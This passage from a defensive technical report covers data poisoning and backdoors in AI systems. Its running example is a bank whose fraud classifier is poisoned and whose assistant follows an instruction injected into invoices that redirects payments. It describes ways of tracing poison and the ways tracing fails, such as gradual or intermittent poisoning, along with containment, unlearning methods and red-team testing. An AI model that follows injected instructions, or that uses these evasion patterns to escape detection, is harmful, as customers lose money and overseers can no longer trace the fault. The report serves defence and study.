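The comparison gave a clear signal in the tests. For one backdoor in an image classifier, the loss for the wrong answer was 0.09 before the model forgot any data. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 when it forgot a poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, eight with images and one with malware, using 1,000 failing inputs for each. Precision was at least 98.4 percent and recall at least 96.8 percent. Precision matters because a false match could lead the bank to accuse an honest customer. Tracing took between 2 minutes and about 3.5 hours. The spectral signatures method, when used for tracing, did well against simple backdoors but reached only 2.1 percent precision on the malware attack.

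The researchers also tried to defeat their own method. They say the best countermeasure reduced precision and recall by less than 4 percent, but one of their tables shows precision falling from 99.8 to 94.1 percent after the attacker added 10,000 examples designed to blur the clusters. That countermeasure also reduced the attack's success rate to 21 percent.

These results are from models trained once on a fixed dataset, and the investigator still had all of it. In the standard backdoor attacks, 10 percent of the training data was also poisoned. Tracing is unlikely to be as accurate when only 250 of 155 million documents are poisoned, because dividing the data into two clusters could easily leave the poisoned documents mixed with millions of clean ones.

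Later work extends tracing to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that identifies the participants who poisoned the model.

### Influence functions and TracIn

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had been missing, without retraining it. Let *a* be the failing input paired with the wrong answer the model gave, *z* a training example, and *n* the number of examples. Removing *z* changes the loss on *a* by approximately

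(1/*n*) ∇ℓ(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*).

*H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. A large positive result means that the wrong answer would have been less likely without *z*. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the average loss and that removing one example moves the weights only slightly.

The Hessian has one entry for each pair of weights. A network with a million weights would need a trillion entries, so software has to approximate the calculation. When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace a backdoor on CIFAR10, a collection of small images, precision and recall were both under 69 percent. They attribute the poor accuracy to the fact that a backdoor needs many poisoned examples, each of which contributes little. On the larger ImageNet collection, the calculation hadn't finished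 after 15 days on four graphics processors.

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training process. One training step on *z* moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(*z*), where η is the step size, and so changes the loss on *a* by about −η∇ℓ(*a*)·∇ℓ(*z*). TracIn adds up these effects with the opposite sign at saved checkpoints *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on:

TracIn(*z*, *a*) = Σ ηₖ ∇ℓ(*w*ₖ, *a*) · ∇ℓ(*w*ₖ, *z*).

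A high total means training on *z* pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The method samples training only at checkpoints, so it can miss what happened between them. It also counts changes from *z* that later training may have undone.

Both methods require a great deal of computation for large language models. To calculate TracIn scores for all its training documents, a developer would have to process the whole collection again at every checkpoint used. If the original training went through the data once, using ten checkpoints would take about ten times as much computation as the training did.

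The ranking also has to be very accurate. Even if a method ranks a random poisoned document above a random clean one 99.9 percent of the time, mistakes add up in a large dataset. With 155 million clean documents, an average of about 155,000 would still rank above each poisoned one.

Recent evidence on large models gives little reason for confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list influence functions among the techniques for white-box access, but add that "scale and tooling limits" apply. The TracLLM experiments are a more direct warning, although they traced causes in the input. Gradients in the 8-billion-weight model identified malicious passages with a precision of only 0.05 to 0.33, probably because gradients are noisy when the input is long. Developers can test an attribution method on their own model by planting harmless examples with a known effect and checking whether the method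 finds them.

### Why tracing fails when the model keeps updating

Suppose an attacker plants payments in the fraud classifier's training data on day 12. The bank trains on a 30-day window every night, so it uses the planted payments through the night of day 41. On the night of day 42, the window covers days 13 to 42, so by day 43 the planted payments have left the data.

The effect of the poisoned data remains after the data is gone, because each night's training starts from the previous night's weights, which the poison has shifted. If each night of clean training leaves 95 percent of that shift, 0.95²⁸, or about 24 percent, remains after 28 nights. If the bank started from random weights every night, the effect would disappear with the data.

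An investigator who runs an influence function on day 43 therefore examines 30 days of payments that don't include the ones that corrupted the model. The calculation still ranks the payments, so some harmless ones will come out on top. The formula also assumes that the weights are at the minimum for the current window, but they aren't, because they still reflect old data.

The order of the training data also affects the trained model. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards the example's label. If the labels arrive in the order 1, 0, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the order 0, 1, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. A list of the training examples therefore isn't enough to explain the final weight. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) lists random ordering, random starting weights and unpredictable hardware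 behaviour among the reasons why investigators struggle to reproduce an identical model.

When a model learns continuously, data from its operation becomes training data, so its own decisions shape its later labels. Suppose the poison causes the bank's classifier to accept 50 extra frauds a day. Over 30 days that makes 1,500, of which about 1,000 are still labelled "honest" because of the 45-day reporting delay. These payments keep training the classifier to make the same mistake after the original poison has left the training window. An investigator may trace the error to these payments and conclude that the attack began weeks later than it did.

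Deleted data causes a simpler problem. Neither formula can score a payment that the bank no longer has, perhaps because a customer had a legal right to have the record erased. If the bank has also overwritten an old checkpoint, it can try to build an approximate copy from the payments and scores in its logs. Schneider and Breitinger consider such records of actual decisions more useful for this than training data, which shows only what the model was supposed to learn.

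### Searching the saved checkpoints

The bank can avoid much of this difficulty if it keeps its nightly checkpoints. Suppose a customer reports a fraud on day 43, and the bank has 40 checkpoints, from the nights of days 3 to 42. The newest one still accepts the fraudulent payment. An investigator can find the first checkpoint that accepts it by testing one near the middle and discarding half of the candidates each time. For 40 checkpoints this takes at most six tests, and here it takes five:

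| Test | Checkpoint | Decision on the payment | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night 22 | Accepts | Nights 3 to 22 |
| 2 | Night 12 | Accepts | Nights 3 to 12 |
| 3 | Night 7 | Blocks | Nights 8 to 12 |
| 4 | Night 9 | Blocks | Nights 10 to 12 |
| 5 | Night 11 | Blocks | Night 12 |

The investigator has to use the exact numbers that the classifier received at the time. One of those numbers might describe the customer's usual spending, and if the bank recalculated it on day 43, the result would reflect a month of later payments.

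The search shows that something changed on night 12, most likely because of that day's new transactions. But the bank also dropped the oldest day from the window that night, and it may have corrected labels or installed new code. To check, the bank retrains from the night 11 checkpoint with and without the day 12 batch, running each version several times with different random orders. If the classifier accepts the payment only when the batch is included, the batch is responsible.

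The investigator can then use TracIn or clustering to search one million payments for the planted ones. Running TracIn over all 40 nights would have meant scoring 30 million payments at each checkpoint, for a total of 1.2 billion scores. The investigator next examines the accounts behind the highest-scoring payments.

The same search works on nightly copies of the retrieval store. It can also work on dated versions of the assistant's model if the supplier still offers them, though each test then requires many replays because the answers vary.

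Halving fails if the attacker poisoned the model gradually. Suppose the attacker lowered the payment's fraud score by 0.01 a night, from 0.90 to 0.50 over 40 nights, and the bank blocks payments that score above 0.70. The search would find the night on which the score reached 0.70, but that night's batch caused only one-fortieth of the change, so removing it would barely affect the score.

The search also fails if the effect comes and goes. Suppose the classifier accepted the payment from night 12 to night 20, blocked it from night 21 to night 30, and has accepted it since. The first test, on night 22, would show a block, so the investigator would discard the earlier nights and eventually blame night 31. The failure can also disappear as the poison's effect fades. If the poison had lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.50 and the score recovered in proportion to the weights, the classifier would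 block the payment again after 14 nights of clean training. An investigator who tested only the newest checkpoint would then find nothing wrong.

Since the fraud classifier can score a payment in a fraction of a second, the bank should test all 40 checkpoints and plot the scores. A sudden drop suggests that one batch caused the problem, while a steady decline suggests that many did. If the scores rise and fall, the investigator can retrain one checkpoint a few times to see how much the score varies by chance, then examine each drop separately.

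## Containing the attack, repairing the system and testing the defence

By 16:00 on 5 October, the bank's investigators have found the injected sentence in five invoices. Customers are still using the assistant, and a sixth invoice may include the same instruction in different words. The bank therefore has to contain the attack (stop it from doing more harm) before anyone knows its full extent. Staff then have to repair the system and check that the repair worked.

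Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that an organisation takes longer to return to normal if it watches the attacker or investigates thoroughly. NIST published their guide as SP 800-61 revision 3, replacing a 2012 edition. Nelson and colleagues write that organisations in 2012 usually recovered from an incident within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

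### What to switch off

The guide covers computer systems in general, while CoSAI's framework lists containment measures for different designs of language model system: filtering for a plain chatbot, isolating sessions for one with memory, quarantining sources for one with retrieval, and disabling tools for one that can act. The bank's assistant may need all of these. For the fraud classifier, the bank can stop the nightly training or return to an earlier checkpoint.

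| Measure | What it stops | Service it costs | Evidence it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the payment tool | New payments by the assistant | Customers have to enter payments themselves | Little, though investigators see no further attempts to pay |
| Freeze the classifier's training | New poison entering the weights | The classifier learns nothing about new fraud | None, but old training data still expires unless staff stop its deletion |
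| Isolate the memory | Planted notes reaching the model | The assistant ignores customers' preferences | The notes, if staff reset the memory instead of blocking access to it |
| Quarantine documents | Retrieval of the planted text | Answers that depend on those documents | The text and its upload record, if staff delete them |
| Return to an earlier model | Behaviour learned since that version | Everything useful learned since then | The current checkpoint, if the old one overwrites it |

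The bank should disable the payment tool in the ordinary code that makes payments. Adding "do not make payments" to the standing instructions would leave the tool available to a model that has already followed an attacker's instructions once.

For plain chatbots, CoSAI also suggests lowering the temperature to make the output less random, but this can make an attack more likely to succeed. If an injection gives the wrong account number a 60 percent chance of appearing and the right one 40 percent, software running at a temperature of zero will pick the wrong number every time.

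CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, but if the assistant makes 20,000 payments a day, about 140 go out during ten minutes of copying. The bank can disable the payment tool first, because this destroys little evidence. It can then copy the documents and notes before quarantining them.

Some measures on CoSAI's list, such as purging conversation history, delete evidence. But its sample playbook for planted memories calls for blocking access to the suspicious notes, sending analysts a snapshot, and deleting or relabelling the notes only after the analysts have examined them.

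In another sample playbook, the response to a prompt injection depends on how it entered the system. If a user typed it, the software suspends the session. If it came from a retrieved document, the software checks the document more strictly, ranks it lower or removes its content. If it is in an agent's configuration, staff take the agent offline. Ranking a document lower is weak containment, because the software may still retrieve it when few other documents match the question.

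The sample playbook for poisoned training data covers only detection. Its steps are to scan the data and have a person review the anomaly scores. The bank itself has to write the remaining steps for its classifier.

### Who decides, and for how long

Nelson and colleagues recommend considering how long each measure should last. Their examples are an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks, and a permanent solution. The bank could disable all payments by the assistant for a few hours. Then, while the bank searches for more invoices, it could allow only payments to payees the customer has already approved. As a permanent measure, it could require customers to confirm every new payee outside the chat.

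In CoSAI's example division of responsibilities, an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team advises. Waiting for legal advice overnight could do more harm than an unnecessary shutdown. The bank should authorise the engineer on duty to disable only the payment tool without prior approval, and require the commander's approval to shut down the whole assistant.

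Nelson and colleagues also suggest letting outside companies contain some incidents automatically. For example, the bank's supplier could suspend a key when its traffic suddenly changes. This would stop the assistant for every customer, so the bank should agree on the conditions with the supplier beforehand.

### Removing the cause from the assistant

To repair the damage from the invoices, the bank has to find everything the software made from them, but it doesn't have to retrain a model. The assistant may have saved the false account number as a note about the merchant. The retrieval software also keeps a numerical description of each passage, called an embedding, which it uses to find similar text. CoSAI recommends rebuilding the embeddings after removing poisoned data.

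The bank also needs to label the false payments as fraud in the fraud classifier's training data before the next update.

Restoring the whole retrieval store from a backup is riskier than removing the invoices one by one. The earliest known invoice arrived on 2 October, so a backup from 3 October contains it. Restoring a backup from 1 October would remove that invoice but also discard four days of genuine uploads. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them.

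The model can still follow instructions in a document, so the bank has to change the tool's permissions as well.

### Four ways to repair a trained model

If an attack has changed a model's weights, deleting the planted data doesn't change them back. The bank can choose among four repairs:

| Repair | What staff need | What can go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier checkpoint | The date of the first poison and a checkpoint from before it | They choose a checkpoint that is too recent | Minutes of work, but the loss of all later learning |
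| Retraining without the bad data | The training data and a list of the poison | Poison missing from the list gets back in | A full training run |
| Retraining only the affected parts | A model built in separate parts from the start | The poison is in every part | Part of a training run, extra storage and sometimes accuracy |
| Approximate unlearning | The weights and usually a list of the poison | Traces of the attack remain | Usually much less than a full training run |

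### Why day 39 is too late and day 11 is expensive

In the earlier example, an attacker planted payments in the fraud classifier's training data on day 12. Suppose that on day 43 a customer reports a fraudulent payment made on day 40. Restoring the checkpoint from day 39, the day before the fraud, would not remove the effect of the attack. The bank trained that checkpoint on data from days 10 to 39, which included the planted payments. The planted payments had also affected its starting weights since the night of day 12.

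The search through saved checkpoints found that the last one from before the poisoning was saved on the night of day 11. Restoring it discards 31 nightly updates. That model was trained on data from days −18 to 11 and the newest one on data from days 13 to 42, so their training windows don't overlap. The older model hasn't seen any type of fraud that first appeared in the past month.

Whether rolling back to the old model is acceptable depends on how many frauds each model misses. Suppose the poison makes the current classifier miss 50 more frauds a day than a clean, up-to-date one would. If the old model would miss only 30 more, rolling back catches 20 more frauds a day. If it would miss 80 more, rolling back lets more fraud through, and the bank should keep the current model for now and add a rule that blocks the known pattern. Staff can estimate these numbers by running both models on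 recently confirmed frauds, although many recent frauds will still be unreported.

Nightly training has to stay off after the rollback because the next update would use data from days 14 to 43. That data includes about 1,000 frauds that the poisoned model accepted and that are still labelled "honest".

A better long-term repair is to retrain from new random weights. By day 43 the planted payments have left the window, so the bank can train on days 13 to 42 once it has corrected the labels of known frauds and held back payments that resemble them. The rollback can protect customers during retraining.

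### When the list of poison is incomplete

If the bank discovers the attack on day 30, it has to remove the planted payments from its data before retraining. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that with 1 percent of the training data manipulated, retraining failed to remove the harm even when investigators knew 80 percent of the manipulated examples.

If the attacker planted 250 payments and the bank found 200, the remaining 50 might keep the attack working. If the bank is confident that all the poison arrived on day 12, it can discard all of that day's data. It loses about 3 percent of its training data but no longer needs a complete list of the planted payments. This doesn't work for an attack spread over many days.

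### Retraining only the affected parts

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced SISA, a way of training that makes later deletion cheaper. The name stands for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. A separate model learns from each shard.
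3. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model's weights before adding each new one.
4. When a new input arrives, the models vote on the answer.
5. To remove an example, the developer goes back to the weights saved before its slice and retrains that one model from there, leaving out the example.

With 20 equal shards, removing one example affects one-twentieth of the data. Slicing each shard reduces retraining further. For a shard with *R* equal slices, retraining takes on average (2*R* + 1)/(3*R*) of the shard's original training time, assuming that each stage of training makes the same number of passes over all the slices added so far and that the unwanted example is equally likely to be in any slice. With 50 slices this is 67 percent, but the 20 shards together then require 1,000 saved sets of weights.

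With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image collection, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions. Accuracy there, which counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses, fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced such losses to about 2 points.

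Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy requests and did not consider poisoning. They found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three deletions per shard, or about 60 deletions across 20 shards. If an attacker's 250 payments are scattered at random over 20 shards, practically every shard will contain some, and the bank will have to retrain every model.

The bank could instead use one shard for each day. The poison from day 12 would then affect only one of the 30 models, which would have one vote. But fraud reports keep changing the labels of payments from the past 45 days, so the bank would have to retrain most of the models every night. Each model would also learn from only one day of payments. SISA is a better fit for data whose labels rarely change.

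### Tests of approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the bad data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods under favourable conditions, giving each one a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10 percent of the computation used in the original training.

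The researchers used ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 50,000 small images, and GPT-2, an early language model with 355 million weights, on 25,000 film reviews. They tried four kinds of poison:

- Indiscriminate poison lowers the image classifier's accuracy in general.
- Targeted poison makes it misclassify particular images.
- Backdoor poison makes the language model misjudge reviews that contain a trigger word.
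- Gaussian poison adds random noise to training examples. It does little harm, but lets researchers measure whether the model still carries traces of those examples.

To measure these traces, they calculated

*I* = (*g* · *ξ*) / (*ε*‖*g*‖),

where *ξ* is the noise added to an example, *ε* is the size of that noise, and *g* shows how the model's error would change if the original example changed slightly. If the model has never seen the noise, *I* averages zero over many examples. An average clearly above zero after unlearning means that traces remain.

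No method removed all four kinds of poison. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after indiscriminate poisoning, followed by 10 epochs (passes over the data) of training with each method, a tenth of the original training.

| Treatment | Accuracy with 750 poisoned images | Accuracy with 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
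| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses a "teacher" model to guide a "student" | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poison | 10% | 10% |

Further training on clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it typically failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of those two on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. Against indiscriminate poison, it left the image classifier no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. The bank therefore can't choose a method just because it worked on another model or against another attack.

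The paper's summary describes SCRUB as failing completely against indiscriminate poison, but with 1,250 poisoned images SCRUB recovered about 14.5 of the 19.6 percentage points lost to the attack. It did fail to meet the stricter standard of matching retraining.

### Why clean training may leave a backdoor

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. The first is that removing poison requires a larger change to the weights than removing the same number of random clean examples, so a method may reach its computing limit before it finishes. The second is that the required change points in a direction that clean data hardly affects.

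A simple fraud model shows how this can happen. Suppose one input is 1 when a payment contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. In logistic regression, each training example changes that input's weight in proportion to

(*p* − *y*)*x*,

where *p* is the model's prediction, *y* is the label and *x* is the input. Clean payments never contain the trigger, so *x* is always 0 and the weight doesn't move, however long the training continues. The earlier example assumed that clean training removes 5 percent of the poison's effect each night, but for a backdoor like this it would remove nothing.

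The researchers also found that most methods did well on a standard membership inference test, although the Gaussian test showed that traces remained. An auditor who used only the standard test could wrongly approve the repaired model.

### Whether later methods do better

Some methods have worked against particular attacks. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that a method called SSD removed one type of backdoor from a model when investigators had identified only 10 percent of the poisoned data. SSD weakens the weights that matter more for the known poison than for the rest of the data. But it didn't fully remove the poison when Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it as one of the eight methods in their study.

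*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) makes SSD less sensitive to outliers. It reports that the modified method removes poison better than SSD and reduces accuracy by an average of 1.41 percent, compared with 5.68 percent for SSD. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to help unlearn poison.

*MUBox* (2025) later compared unlearning methods on ResNet-18 with up to 5,000 known poisoned examples. One method best balanced accuracy and removal when the attacker had changed labels, but results varied considerably with the type of attack and the setting. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues still conclude that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

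Attackers can also make repairs take more computation. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned data designed to target unlearning methods that guarantee a limit on their error. Removing this data pushes the estimated error over the limit, so the operator has to retrain the model anyway.

The bank should fully retrain its fraud classifier, because it already trains one every night and can probably afford to. Approximate unlearning is more attractive to the supplier of a large language model, because full retraining costs the supplier far more. The supplier should use approximate unlearning only if the repaired model passes tests against the actual attack.

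### Testing the repair

Staff begin by rerunning the original attack with a dummy payment tool. Suppose the repaired assistant handles 60 attempts without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, it would pass all 60 with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The bank can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 5 percent. If attackers made 100 such attempts, up to about five might still succeed on average. More tests lower this limit:

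| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 60 tests would raise the limit to about 7.7 percent. The staff should then find the cause, not just run more tests until the percentage looks acceptable.

The calculation assumes independent tests of the kind of attack the bank is worried about. Sixty replays of one invoice show only how the assistant handles that invoice. The fraud classifier always gives the same payment the same score, so 60 replays count as one test. The bank needs variants, such as reworded instructions, other languages, different kinds of document, and payments with other merchants and amounts. Someone who knows how the repair works but did not make it should write them, because real attackers will also adapt. Even then, the limit applies only to attacks like those tested.

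The original attack also has to work reliably on the unrepaired system, or passing the test is weak evidence that the repair worked. If an attack succeeds only 3 percent of the time, an unrepaired system has about a 16 percent chance of passing 60 tests in a row.

The bank then checks how the repaired model handles ordinary payments, because a classifier that blocks every payment would pass all the attack tests. Staff should compare the repaired model with the last trusted one on known frauds and genuine payments. They should also check small groups, such as business customers, separately, because a serious loss of accuracy there may hardly change the average.

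### How long to keep watching

Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring restored systems and declaring the end of recovery according to set criteria. For the bank, one criterion should be the time since the repair. The poison arrived on day 12 and a customer reported the fraud on day 43, 31 days later. Because some customers take 45 days to report a fraud, the bank has to wait 76 days after the repair to learn about nearly all frauds from the first 31 days.

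A lack of complaints after two weeks would mean little. If reports are spread evenly over the 45 days after each fraud, the bank would have heard about only 16 percent of the frauds committed in those two weeks.

Rarely used documents create a similar problem. If the assistant retrieves such a document once every ten days on average, staff need to watch for 30 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one retrieval. They can save time by themselves asking the assistant about rare procedures.

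### Turning the tests into a regular exercise

An organisation that tests its defences only after real attacks will get little practice. CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises every quarter, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. It also recommends technical drills in containment and recovery, and simulated attacks based on the MITRE ATLAS catalogue.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with government and industry in 2024. CISA drew on them for its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025, which mainly explains how organisations can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A bank can use the playbook to decide whom to call and what to tell them, but not to measure how well it can detect an attack or repair the damage.

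To measure that, the bank's red team can write down the details of its attacks, seal them, and then stage the attacks. It should use test accounts, dummy payments and harmless instructions, and list everything it plants so that it can all be removed afterwards. For training attacks, it should poison a copy of the fraud classifier, never the one that protects customers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
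|---|---|---|
| Share detected | Attacks that staff recognised, divided by all staged attacks | Counting an alert that nobody read |
| Time to detection | Time from the attack's entry until a person recognises it | Leaving out attacks that nobody detected |
| Share reconstructed from logs alone | Facts the investigators got right, divided by all the facts on the red team's sealed list | Letting investigators question the red team |
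| Time to a clean model | Time from detection until the repaired system passes its tests | Stopping the clock when the rollback finishes |

Suppose staff detect three of five attacks, after 10 minutes, 2 hours and 6 hours. The median detection time for those three is 2 hours, but this is misleading because it leaves out the two missed attacks. Counting the missed attacks as slower than any detected one raises the median to 6 hours.

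The sealed list should include where the attack entered, when it began, which customers it affected, and what the model read and did. A low score often means the bank needs to record more, such as the version of each retrieved document.

Small exercises give only rough results. If staff detect 16 of 20 attacks, the true detection rate for such attacks could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. The bank should repeat some attacks each quarter so that it can see changes, and replace others so that staff don't learn to recognise the test. Announcing the exercise in advance makes detection look faster than it would be on an ordinary night.

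### A one-page acceptance test

The pass marks below are examples for the imaginary bank. An organisation should set its own according to the losses it can tolerate.

| When | Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Copies of the evidence match their recorded hashes | All match |
| Before the repair | The chosen checkpoint or backup is older than the first known poison and shows no other sign of tampering | Confirmed by someone outside the repair team |
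| Before reopening | Search for planted items and anything the software made from them | None left in use |
| Before reopening | Replay the original attack, if its result can vary | No failures in 60 attempts |
| Before reopening | Try different variants written by someone outside the repair team | No failures in 300 attempts |
| Before reopening | Fraud caught on a fixed test set | No more than 1 percentage point below the last trusted model |
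| Before reopening | Genuine payments blocked | No more than 0.2 percentage points above the last trusted model |
| After reopening | Watch for the original delay plus the reporting delay | No recurrence in 76 days |
| Every quarter | Disable the payment tool without warning | Done within 5 minutes |
| Every quarter | Share of 20 staged attacks detected | At least 18 |
| Every quarter | Median time to detection, counting missed attacks | Under 1 hour for the assistant; under 7 days for the classifier |
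| Every quarter | Facts reconstructed from logs alone | At least 90 percent |
| Every quarter | Time from detection to a system that passes the reopening checks | Under 24 hours for the assistant; under 72 hours for the classifier |
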